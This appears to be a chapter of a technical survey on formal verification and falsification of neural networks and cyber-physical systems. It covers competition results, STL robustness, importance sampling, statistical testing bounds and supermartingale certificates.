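VNN-COMP has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 main benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 separate checks. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, won in both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the checks (94%), proving 1,982 requirements and refuting 1,182.

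Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 checks. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who also worked on the ACAS Xu analysis, built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. The organisers' deliberately simple baseline tool solved 46% of the checks.

Many of the requirements concern **local robustness**, meaning that small changes to an input, such as to its pixel values, do not change the network's answer. Others limit the error of a network that predicts the remaining life of an aircraft part, or require that a network's plan for a power grid stay within the limits of the lines. The networks have between a few hundred and 138 million parameters.

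Almost a third of all the checks come from one benchmark, which uses small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved every one of these checks, but without them its share only falls from 94% to 91%. It did less well on harder benchmarks, solving 38 of 60 checks on image classifiers that the organisers selected partly because earlier attempts had run out of time, and 123 of 200 on vision transformers, which are image networks with an architecture similar to that of language models.

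The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 checks on the network with 138 million parameters, whereas the vision transformers, which are harder to verify, have fewer than 80,000. The transformer benchmark already uses shallow, narrow networks so that verifiers can handle them, and these networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

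Not every result listed as "proved" is backed by a proof. The competition accepts a tool's report that a requirement holds unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample. SobolBox, one of the entrants, earned points for reporting that requirements hold, although it infers this from samples and its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound".

ACT, which came tenth overall, reported that all 200 requirements on the vision transformers hold, far more than the winner could prove. We can't tell from the scores whether this is a real advance or an error, because the benchmark's designers had removed most of the images for which they could find a counterexample. The organisers have set a longer-term goal of requiring proofs that others can check.

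Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Rounding can also make a proof unreliable in practice. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verifiers calculate with exact real numbers, while computers run networks with limited precision. A requirement that holds by a very small margin in the proof could therefore fail on the computer.

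One benchmark, cersyve, applies these tools to barrier certificates of the kind described above. Each of its networks combines a certificate with a controller and the motion of the system it controls. Within a bounded region, the verifier must show that no state the certificate marks as safe violates the safety constraint, and that a step from a marked state always leads to another marked state. These are the conditions for an inductive invariant, so checking one step is enough for the result to hold over any number of steps. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six certificates correct and refuting six. The systems are small, with two to six state variables and networks of at most about 4,000 parameters.

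### Networks in a closed loop

Without a certificate, a verifier has to track the controller and its environment through time. At each control step, it computes a set that contains all possible states, bounds the commands the network can give in those states, and encloses the motion those commands can cause. The next step starts from the result, so any overestimate carries over.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did this on 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table gives results for 11 of the benchmarks, some of which have several versions. A dash means the tool reported no result.

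| Benchmark | Time window | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| TORA (a cart on a spring), stay within limits | 20 s | proved | proved | – | proved |
| TORA, reach a target (two controllers) | 5 s | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| Simple car, reach a target | 10 s | proved | proved | – | proved |
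| Single pendulum | 1 s | proved | proved | refuted | proved |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | undecided | proved | – | proved |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | 0.4 s | refuted | refuted | – | refuted |
| Airplane | 2 s | refuted | refuted | – | refuted |
| Attitude control | 3 s | proved | proved | unclear | proved |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | proved | proved | – | undecided |
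| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | undecided | – | – | undecided |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 6 s | proved | proved | – | undecided |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 6 s | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 10 s | proved for fewer starting states | undecided | – | – |

The immrax results are not fully comparable with the others because immrax assumes that the controller updates its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals. This explains why it refuted the pendulum requirement that the other tools proved. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list the immrax result as a refutation in one place and describe it as a proof in another.

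Results on the quadrotor benchmark depended heavily on the method. CORA finished its proof in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach split the starting states into 1,024 groups and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could complete a proof only after narrowing the ranges of starting positions and speeds to a hundredth of their original width. Its simulations suggested that the controller also works from the full range, but its enclosures were too large to prove it.

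No tool solved the docking benchmark, in which one spacecraft approaches another under a speed limit that falls as they get closer. CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its computed set of reachable states grew uncontrollably. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear form of the speed limit. The margin is also very small. In the closest and fastest starting state, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, so even a slight over-approximation can cross it. JuliaReach did find a proof when it halved the range of starting speeds.

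The way designers train a controller can also make it easier to verify. On the robot navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the standard way, but just over two seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of possible states.

### A bad start and a short window

The remaining benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a neural network version of ACAS X. Nine small networks issue an advisory every second for ten seconds, and the aircraft must stay at least 100 feet apart vertically. One aircraft starts about 130 feet above the other, descending at one of four speeds from 19.5 to 28.5 feet per second. The tools could not efficiently cover every possible pilot response, so they fixed the response in advance. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closest, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the requirement for the slowest descent and refuted it for the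 other three. With moderate responses, they proved it for the two slowest descents.

These refutations do not necessarily show that the networks gave bad advice, because from some starting states no advisory could have kept the aircraft at least 100 feet apart. The benchmark limits acceleration to a third of gravity. If the aircraft start 129 feet apart and the upper one is descending at 25.5 feet per second or more, even accelerating upward at that limit immediately leaves them less than 100 feet apart two seconds later. The ACAS X theorem excludes such cases by restricting the starting state, just as the braking rule excludes a robot that starts 10 cm from the door at full speed.

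More importantly, the ACAS X theorem covers encounters of any length, while the VerticalCAS proofs cover ten seconds. Apart from docking, no benchmark in this competition has a time window longer than 20 seconds. Verification gets harder with the number of control steps as well as the length of the window. The pole-balancing controller acts every 0.02 s, so a tool has to enclose its behaviour 500 times in a row to cover ten seconds. CORA succeeded only with the ranges of starting states shrunk to 40% of their original width.

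Progress on these problems is slower than on single networks. Sasaki and colleagues found that the four tools settled essentially the same cases in 2026 as in 2025. The most notable improvement was that JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

The proofs also depend on a fixed controller and known equations of motion. None of the networks learns while it runs, and the benchmark equations have little or no uncertainty. The simple car's acceleration, for example, has an unknown disturbance of at most 0.0001.

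In the cruise control benchmark, which all four tools solved, the car in front brakes suddenly and the controller has to keep a safe distance for five seconds. The proofs do not cover what happens after that, although according to the benchmark's equations the car in front is still braking and travelling at about 23 m/s when the five seconds end.

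## Searching for bad states by simulation and testing

A proof that the robot never hits the door requires equations for its motion, but engineers often have only a simulator. They can choose a starting position and a sequence of events, such as people shutting the door at particular times, and see what the robot does. They can't try every sequence, so they search for one in which the robot hits the door.

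This search works well for requirements to avoid a bad state. Every violation happens within a finite run, so anyone with the same simulator and inputs can replay it. Safe runs that come close to a violation can also guide the search. If the robot nearly hit the door when somebody shut it after 6 seconds, the search can try 6.1 seconds next.

### Scoring a run

**Signal temporal logic** (STL) is a temporal logic for quantities that vary continuously, such as distance and speed. Its operators have time limits, so G_[0,4] p means that p is true at every moment from 0 to 4 seconds. STL also gives each run a score, called its robustness, that measures the margin by which the run meets a requirement (positive) or violates it (negative).

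Suppose the door is shut and the robot must keep at least 1 m from it for four seconds. If d(t) is the robot's distance from the door at time t, the requirement is G_[0,4] (d ≥ 1), and the score is the smallest margin during the run:

ρ = min (d(t) − 1), taken over all t from 0 to 4.

The table shows two runs, with one reading per second. In run B the robot brakes slightly later.

| | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Score |
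|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: distance (m) | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | |
| Run A: margin (m) | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **+0.4** |
| Run B: distance (m) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| Run B: margin (m) | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | **−0.2** |

A yes-or-no check would give run A the same result as a run in which the robot never leaves cell 1, but the score shows that run A came within 40 cm of a violation.

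*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the standard rules for scoring longer formulas. "Not" changes the sign of a score. "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" takes the lowest score in the time window, and "eventually" takes the highest.

These rules can hide useful information when a formula mixes different units. One benchmark requirement for a car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 35 for the first four seconds. A run meets this requirement if the engine reaches 3,000 or the speed stays below 35, so its score is the larger of the two margins. If the engine reaches 3,500, the score is at least 500 whatever the car's speed, so it doesn't show whether a change in speed brought the run closer to violating the requirement.

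### Falsification as an optimisation problem

Falsification is a search for a run with a negative score. It usually works as a loop:

1. Describe the inputs to the simulator with a short list of numbers.
2. Simulate the run that these inputs produce.
3. Compute its score.
4. If the score is negative, stop and report the run. Otherwise choose new inputs that seem likely to score lower, and repeat.

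Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues illustrate the loop with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Seven numbers describe the throttle over time and three describe the brake, so the search has ten dimensions. With full throttle at the first three points, none afterwards and no braking, the car peaks at 119.6, scoring +0.42. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, which violates the limit and scores −0.21.

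Most of the difficulty is in step 4. Because the score is built from minima and maxima, the moment of the run it depends on can change suddenly, and a search can get stuck near a run that is only locally the worst. Some tools therefore fit a fast approximate model to the runs so far and search that instead. Others use reinforcement learning or get the next inputs from a language model. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' tool gives the language model the names of the signals, such as "throttle" and "speed", and the moment at which the margin was smallest.

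### The 2026 falsification competition

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools on a shared set of simulated systems. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, of at most 1,500 simulations each. The organisers replayed the inputs the teams submitted where their checking software supported the benchmark. They couldn't confirm some violations that one tool, FalCAuN, reported, because FalCAuN checks signals only at separate moments and can miss what happens in between.

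On the version of the speed requirement with inputs that change in steps, random sampling found no violation in any of its ten trials. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, found one in every trial, after an average of 31 simulations. GLLMPro, which gets inputs from the language model GPT-5, found one on the first simulation in all ten trials. GPT-5 can use general knowledge about throttles to suggest inputs that make the car go fast.

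This advantage disappears when the names of the signals give less of a hint. Another requirement is that the car stay in fourth gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. GLLMPro needed 161 simulations on average to find a violation, while random sampling needed 48. Khandait and colleagues did not name a winner, partly because some tools did not support every requirement and some needed separate tuning for each experiment.

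One of the competition's benchmarks shows why a search that finds no violation does not prove that none exists. In it, a neural network controls a steam condenser and has to keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. None of the tools that tried this benchmark in 2026 found a violation. But FReaK, a tool that did not take part that year, had found one in all ten of its trials in 2025, after 45 simulations on average.

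Part-X, which also estimates the share of possible inputs that break a requirement, gave an upper bound of zero on this share for the condenser at 95% confidence. FReaK found violations, but they may lie outside the inputs that Part-X considered, because the teams could encode the inputs in different ways. Even so, the bound did not prove that the condenser was safe.

If a model is simple enough, a tool can search it exhaustively instead of sampling it. Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues did this in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* for a drone mission with a limited number of obstacles and no-fly zones. They described the drone's rules and every permitted arrangement of obstacles in one set of logical constraints. A solver then either finds an arrangement and a flight path that violate the mission's requirements, or proves that none exists within the chosen limits. The guarantee covers only a simplified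 drone that moves in steps.

### Rare failures

A falsifier stops once it finds any violation, however unlikely. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes falsification from finding the most likely failure and from estimating how often failures happen. The last two tasks both need a model of how likely each disturbance is.

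Drawing disturbances at random from that model and counting the failures gives an estimate of the failure rate, but it takes many simulations when failures are rare. Suppose that on one trip in 10,000 somebody shuts the door just after the robot reads its sensor, and that one in five of these trips ends in a crash. The crash rate is then one in 50,000, and estimating it with a typical error of 10% would take about five million simulated trips.

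**Importance sampling** makes the dangerous events more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If p(x) is the real probability of a disturbance x and q(x) its probability in the simulation, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. With N simulated runs, the estimated failure rate is

(1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that fail.

For example, an engineer could simulate 1,000 trips, with somebody shutting the door at the critical moment in half of them. About 100 trips would end in a crash. The engineer would weight each crash by the real probability of the door being shut at that moment divided by the simulated probability, which is (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2) = 1/5,000. The estimated probability of a crash is then 100 × 1/5,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in 50,000. If the door were shut only as often as in reality, the engineer would need to simulate about five million trips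 to see 100 crashes.

This correction works only if the simulation can produce every kind of failure, as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states. If the robot can also crash into a runaway trolley but the engineer's simulation contains no trolleys, the estimate omits those crashes and is too low. The engineer therefore needs some idea of where failures occur before measuring how common they are.

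**Adaptive stress testing** uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure. The agent controls the disturbances instead of the vehicle. At every step, its reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, and it receives a penalty if the run ends without a failure. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the agent maximizes its reward by causing a failure with the most probable sequence of disturbances.

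*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive stress testing to the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the disturbances shift where the truck perceives that vehicle to be. In 2,000 simulations with random shifts, the truck never crashed. After 1,000 training runs, adaptive stress testing produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs.

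The same study trained a diffusion model, a type of neural network better known for generating images, to produce sequences of shifts that end in collisions. Only about 3% of its 300 runs caused a collision, but the collisions it found were far more probable under the noise model and more varied than those from adaptive stress testing, which tended to repeat one pattern. Adaptive stress testing might therefore suit an engineer who wants any failure quickly, and the diffusion model one who wants to know which failures matter.

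The algorithms chose the disturbances in order to cause crashes, so neither percentage is a crash rate for the truck. Warner and colleagues also set the size of the perception errors as an upper limit that a sensor should meet, instead of measuring a real sensor. Of the nine collisions that the diffusion model caused, they attributed five to the truck's planning software. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other four.

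A strong enough adversary can defeat any controller, and such failures reveal little about the software. Sitorus and colleagues faced this problem with ships, where a learning agent that steers the surrounding traffic could ram the ship under test. Their reward discourages abrupt changes of course, so the agent searches for collisions that could plausibly happen at sea.

### Scenic and VerifAI

The methods covered so far need a description of the possible inputs. The inputs to a car with a camera are hard to describe because they are a stream of images. A requirement for the camera's neural network is also hard to write, because no formula defines which pixels show a traffic cone.

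*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) introduced a toolkit that avoids both problems. The toolkit varies features of the scene, such as each car's position, and the simulator generates the images. Its requirements apply to the whole vehicle's behavior, such as how far it stays from the cones, so nobody has to write a separate specification for the network.

Engineers can describe the scenes in Scenic, a programming language for specifying which scenes are possible and how likely each one is. A Scenic program might place a parked car at a random point along a lane and another car 5 to 8 m behind it. VerifAI samples scenes from such a program, simulates them and scores each run. It can also use the scores to select which scenes to simulate next.

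In one test by Dreossi and colleagues, a car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to change lanes when they were less than 15 m away. VerifAI varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. When the vehicle behind the cones was orange, the network failed to detect them, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. A programmer choosing tests by hand would be unlikely to think of this combination.

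Scenic is still in use. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, a 2026 paper on testing self-driving cars, combines an extended version of Scenic with a large language model that helps generate the scenarios.

### What clean tests establish

Suppose the robot fails with the same unknown probability p on every trip, independently of its other trips. The probability that it completes N trips without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 0.1% and N is 3,000, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So a robot with a failure rate of 0.1% or higher would have less than a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trips without a failure. If the robot does complete them all, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%.

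The general rule comes from setting (1 − p)ᴺ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms. For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so p ≈ 3/N. After N clean runs, then, the failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, which is known as the **rule of three**. The bound shrinks as N grows but never reaches zero, which matters if the robot has to work for an unlimited time.

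*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) discusses the assumptions behind such calculations. The runs must be independent, which they are not if every test uses the same unusually careful group of people. The failure rate must stay constant, so a software update can invalidate the result. The tests must also contain the same mix of situations as real use.

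The speed benchmark shows how much this last assumption matters. Random sampling found no violation in ten trials of 1,500 simulations each, and for 15,000 clean runs the rule of three gives a failure rate below 0.02%. That figure applies to drivers who set the throttle and brake at random, but a hurried driver who keeps a foot on the throttle breaks the limit every time.

For the same reason, the rule does not apply to a falsifier's runs. Each of its inputs depends on earlier scores, so the runs are neither independent nor typical of real use. A thousand directed simulations without a violation may be more reassuring than a thousand random ones, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

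Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A clever search could find many such faults but miss one that causes a failure every five years, which ordinary use would probably reveal sooner. Engineers can still estimate a failure rate from selected scenarios if they know how often each kind of scenario occurs and weight the results accordingly.

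### How many miles show that a car is safe

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains, the benchmark was the rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

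Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before autonomous cars went on sale. Zhao and colleagues report that most of the industry has since resisted relying on mileage and prefers to test selected dangerous scenarios, mainly because driving the miles costs too much and puts people at risk.

A decade later, Alphabet's Waymo has almost covered the distance. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the company's driverless taxis had travelled 271 million miles. By Waymo's count, they had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. These miles do not refute Kalra and Paddock, because the taxis were already in service when they drove them.

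Fatal crashes are rarer than other crashes, so counting the more common kinds provides useful evidence much sooner. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance. This is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis crash less often than human drivers on the roads where they operate, but it doesn't directly apply to deaths, other cities or later versions of the software.

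### Why "eventually" leaves a tester nothing to find

No finite recording can violate "the robot eventually delivers its parcel", so a falsifier can never report a violation. Testers therefore add a deadline. Every requirement in the 2026 falsification competition has a time limit. One benchmark is a controller for a levitating magnet. The magnet should eventually settle close to its target position after each change of target, but the competition's formula requires it to get close within two seconds and stay there for one second. A falsifier can then search for the slowest recovery. But missing the deadline doesn't refute the original requirement, since a magnet that takes three seconds to settle still settles eventually.

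Models with finitely many states are an exception. The corridor model has 40 states, so any run with 41 steps must visit some state twice. If no delivery occurs between the two visits, and the people at the door can make the same choices again, the robot can repeat that stretch forever. The path into the loop and the loop itself then give a finite description of an infinite run that violates the requirement. For the robot that waits in cell 5 forever, the path is its trip from cell 1 and the loop is a single step.

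If a requirement on the robot includes a condition, a loop violates the requirement only if it satisfies that condition. For example, a loop in which the door stays shut doesn't violate "If people keep opening the door, keep delivering". The two robots that meet head-on repeat a two-step loop of reversing and coming forward again, which violates the requirement if the door is open throughout.

If a finite-state model violates an LTL requirement, it has a counterexample that ends in a loop. A model checker can build a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the runs that break the requirement, and pair each state of the model with each state of the automaton. A violating run passes through accepting pairs infinitely often, and there are finitely many pairs, so it must visit at least one accepting pair twice. The stretch between those visits is a loop that can repeat forever. The model checker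 therefore only has to search for an accepting pair that is reachable from the start and lies on a loop.

Simulators rarely allow this shortcut. A simulated robot's position and speed are decimal numbers that may never return to exactly the same values, and a run that almost repeats could drift away later. The tester also has to see the whole state, which a black-box simulator may hide. Suppose the robot has an internal clock and turns back to try another route after waiting for an hour. A tester who sees only the robot and the door could mistake the first two seconds of waiting for a loop, because the clock's changing value is hidden.

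## Proving that something good keeps happening

An engineer can prove that the robot meets the requirement "keep delivering forever", even though no recording can show a violation of it. The proof needs a countdown to the next delivery and a reason nothing can stop the countdown forever. In the corridor, that reason has to come from an assumption about the people at the door.

### From a formula to an automaton

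LTL requirements vary endlessly, so the standard method first converts each one into the same form, in which the system has to pass through certain states infinitely often. It has three steps:

1. Translate the requirement into a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run by passing through accepting states infinitely often.
2. Let the system and the automaton run side by side. Each state of this combined system, called the **product**, is a pair made up of a system state and an automaton state.
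3. Prove that every run of the product passes through accepting pairs infinitely often.

The automaton gives the product a memory that the system may lack. Suppose the robot's battery charger is in cell 3, and the owners require the robot to keep delivering and keep recharging (G F delivered ∧ G F charged). The robot's position doesn't show whether it has recharged since its last delivery, but a three-state automaton can track this. The automaton waits for a delivery, then waits for a recharge, then enters an accepting state and starts again. It visits the accepting state infinitely often exactly when deliveries and recharges both happen infinitely often.

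The corridor model has 40 states, so its product with this automaton has at most 120 pairs, and a model checker can search them all for a bad loop. If the robot's position is a real number, there are infinitely many pairs, so engineers look for a certificate instead.

The requirements that Büchi automata can express are called **ω-regular**, after the symbol ω for an infinite sequence. They include every requirement that LTL can express and some that it can't, such as "the robot reports its position at every second step, and may or may not report in between".

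### A countdown that depends on other people

For the simpler requirement G F delivered, the countdown W used earlier is the number of moves to the next delivery. W is 0 at delivery and jumps to 17 one step later, because the robot has started its next round trip. The jump is harmless, since it only happens after a delivery.

This countdown stalls while the robot waits at a shut door, so the proof needs a **fairness** assumption, which rules out runs where the environment permanently stops providing an opportunity. Here the assumption is G F open, meaning that people keep opening the door.

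With this assumption, the requirement becomes G F open → G F delivered, which means that either the door is open only finitely often or deliveries happen infinitely often. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate and Ichtchenko, 2026) uses this pattern, "A finitely often or B infinitely often", to build all ω-regular requirements. The pair of conditions A and B is called a Streett pair, and a requirement may combine several such pairs.

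Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, set out the conditions for a certificate for one pair. They state them for systems with chance, but the same conditions work without it. The certificate is a function W that is never negative, and:

- in states where A holds and B doesn't, W falls by at least some fixed amount;
- in states where neither holds, W does not rise;
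- in states where B holds, W may rise.

The robot's countdown meets these conditions, with A as "the door is open" and B as "the robot has just delivered". Whenever the door is open, the robot moves and W falls by one. When the door is shut, the robot either moves, because it is somewhere else in the corridor, or waits and leaves W unchanged. If the door kept opening but deliveries stopped, W would fall infinitely often without rising, which is impossible for a number that can't go below zero.

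The assumption has to suit the controller. Suppose a different robot turns back to cell 1 whenever it finds the door shut and tries again later. People might open the door only while the robot is away. The door would then open infinitely often, but the robot would never get through. The certificate fails for this robot because W rises each time it turns back. A proof that this robot gets through would need the stronger assumption that the door is open infinitely often when the robot is in front of it.

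The proof doesn't show that people behave fairly. Even if they do, it doesn't give a delivery time, since the robot might wait a minute or a decade. To estimate that time, engineers need to know how likely the door is to be open.

### Counting down on average

Suppose the door is open with probability p at each step, independently of what happened before. The robot then needs 1/p steps on average to get through the door. One of these is the move itself, so it spends 1/p − 1 steps waiting. For a robot with a parcel on board, define

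V = cells remaining + (1/p − 1) while the door is still ahead.

If p is 0.25 and the robot is in cell 5, it has five cells to go and an average wait of three steps, so V = 8. At the next step there are two possibilities:

- With probability 0.25 the door is open and the robot moves to cell 6. It has four cells to go and the door is behind it, so V = 4.
- With probability 0.75 the door is shut and V is still 8.

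The average is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 7, so V falls by one on average. Everywhere else the robot moves, and V falls by exactly one.

A **supermartingale** is a quantity that doesn't rise on average. If it also falls by at least a fixed amount on average at each step until the system reaches a goal, it is a **ranking supermartingale**. V starts at eight, falls by one on average with each step before delivery, and can't drop below zero, so the robot needs at most eight steps on average. Because the average fall is exactly one, the expected delivery time is exactly eight steps. The next delivery requires 18 moves and passing the door twice, which takes 18 + 2 × 3 = 24 steps on average.

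The run in which the robot waits forever is still possible in this model, but its probability is zero. The probability that the door stays shut is 0.3% for 20 steps in a row and about 3 in 10 trillion for 100 steps. The probability model therefore makes the fairness assumption unnecessary.

It is a much stronger assumption, although part of the conclusion still holds for some errors in p. If the door is really open at only one step in ten, V as calculated for p = 0.25 still falls by an average of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 per step while the robot waits. The robot therefore still delivers with probability one, but takes 14 steps on average instead of eight. If somebody locks the door for good, V stops falling and the proof no longer applies.

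*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) is about how to detect such errors while a system is running. Its example is a robot that starts 10 units from its target and stops when it is within one unit. At each step, the robot moves 0.01 units forwards with probability 3/4 or slips back the same distance with probability 1/4. The distance to the target falls by 0.005 units per step on average, so the robot should need about 9 ÷ 0.005 = 1,800 steps. But if part of the route is a slope where the robot slips more often, the distance falls more slowly there, or increases on average if the chance of slipping exceeds one half.

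A single slip doesn't disprove the certificate, so the monitor accumulates evidence against it over many steps. A simple version starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.75 after every slip and by 0.75 after every forward step. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, the average factor is exactly 1, and Ville's inequality then gives the score at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the robot runs. Raising the alarm at 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

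### When no countdown exists

Ranking supermartingales can only prove that a system reaches a goal if the expected time to reach it is finite. Abate and Ichtchenko give the example of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets a dollar at a time on a fair coin. The gambler gets into debt with probability one, but the average time it takes is infinite. No ranking supermartingale can prove that the gambler gets into debt, because its existence would imply a finite upper bound on that average.

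The casino lends without limit and tilts the coin slightly against gamblers in debt, so each time they fall into debt, there is some chance that they never get out. The casino wants to prove that every gambler eventually stays in debt forever. Abate and Ichtchenko split such problems into two easier tasks, showing that the system eventually enters a suitable region and showing that it then stays there. Their method gave the first certificates based on ordinary numbers that exist whenever an ω-regular requirement holds with probability one. The result covers systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, possibly without end.

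Kura and Unno had already found a type of certificate that always exists in theory (*A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, 2025). Engineers need software that can find the certificate, but this type is hard to find automatically because it assigns each state a probability distribution instead of a number.

### Training a network to count down

The countdown is obvious in the corridor but may not be in a chip design with many interacting registers. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks to serve as ranking functions for hardware. The network is the proof certificate, and the system being verified is an ordinary circuit.

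The method uses the automaton for the negated requirement, which accepts only violations. For the robot, a violation is a run in which deliveries eventually stop. At any step, the automaton can guess that the last delivery has happened and move to an accepting state, where it stays as long as no further delivery occurs. If another delivery occurs, the automaton has no permitted transition and its run ends.

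The engineer now has to prove that the automaton can't stay in accepting states forever. A ranking function proves this if it never rises, and if it falls at every step that starts in an accepting state. If the corridor door is propped open, the function can be 18 before the guess and the number of moves to the next delivery afterwards. To prove directly that all runs meet the original requirement, the engineer might have to find the right guess for each run. With the negation, the ranking function rules out every guess at once.

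The search for a ranking function goes as follows:

1. Simulate the circuit and the automaton together from random starting states, and record pairs of consecutive states.
2. Train the network until the ranking conditions hold for every recorded pair.
3. Round the network's parameters so that it only needs whole-number arithmetic, and let a solver search all possible steps for one that breaks the conditions.
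4. If the solver finds such a step, add it to the data and train again. If it proves that none exists, the circuit meets the requirement.

In step 2, the training error for a pair is max(0, V(next) − V(now) + ε), where ε is a small positive margin for accepting states and zero for all others. The total error must reach exactly zero, since one bad pair refutes the ranking function. Poor samples can waste time but can't produce a false proof, because the solver checks every step, not only the recorded ones.

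Giacobbe and colleagues tested this on 194 tasks, with a five-hour limit for each. Their standard network had only two hidden layers, with eight and five neurons.

| Tool | Tasks completed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neural model checking | 180 | 93% |
| Leading commercial tool | 156 | 80% |
| nuXmv (academic) | 117 | 60% |
| ABC (academic) | 57 | 29% |

A second commercial tool completed none of the tasks. Training took less than a minute for 70% of the tasks, and the network needed more training after a solver check in only four. The solver's checks took most of the computing time.

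The tasks are different-sized versions of ten designs, so the totals depend heavily on which designs are included. On a video controller, training got stuck and the neural method failed all ten tasks, while the commercial tool completed them all. On a serial transmitter, the other tools finished each task in under a second and the neural method took a few minutes. The method did best on designs with counters and similar arithmetic, where a small network can express the countdown. When training fails, the method gives the engineer neither a proof nor a counterexample.

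The same group's *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* extends the method to safety properties by also training networks as inductive invariants. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the wider research programme, in which a learner proposes a certificate and a verifier checks it. Abate sees an acute need for methods that scale to larger systems. One proposal he describes replaces the solver with statistics from the training samples, which removes the slowest step but gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof.

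### Any requirement at a chosen probability

Often a requirement can't hold with probability one. If there is a small chance that the robot falls down the stairs, no proof can show that it is certain to keep delivering. The owners may instead ask for a probability of at least 99.99%. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, introduced the first certificates that can prove this for any ω-regular requirement. Each one has two parts:

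- The safety part shows that, with at least the chosen probability, the system stays forever in a region where the countdown works.
- The liveness part is the countdown. As long as the system stays in the region, it shows that accepting states of the automaton keep recurring with probability one.

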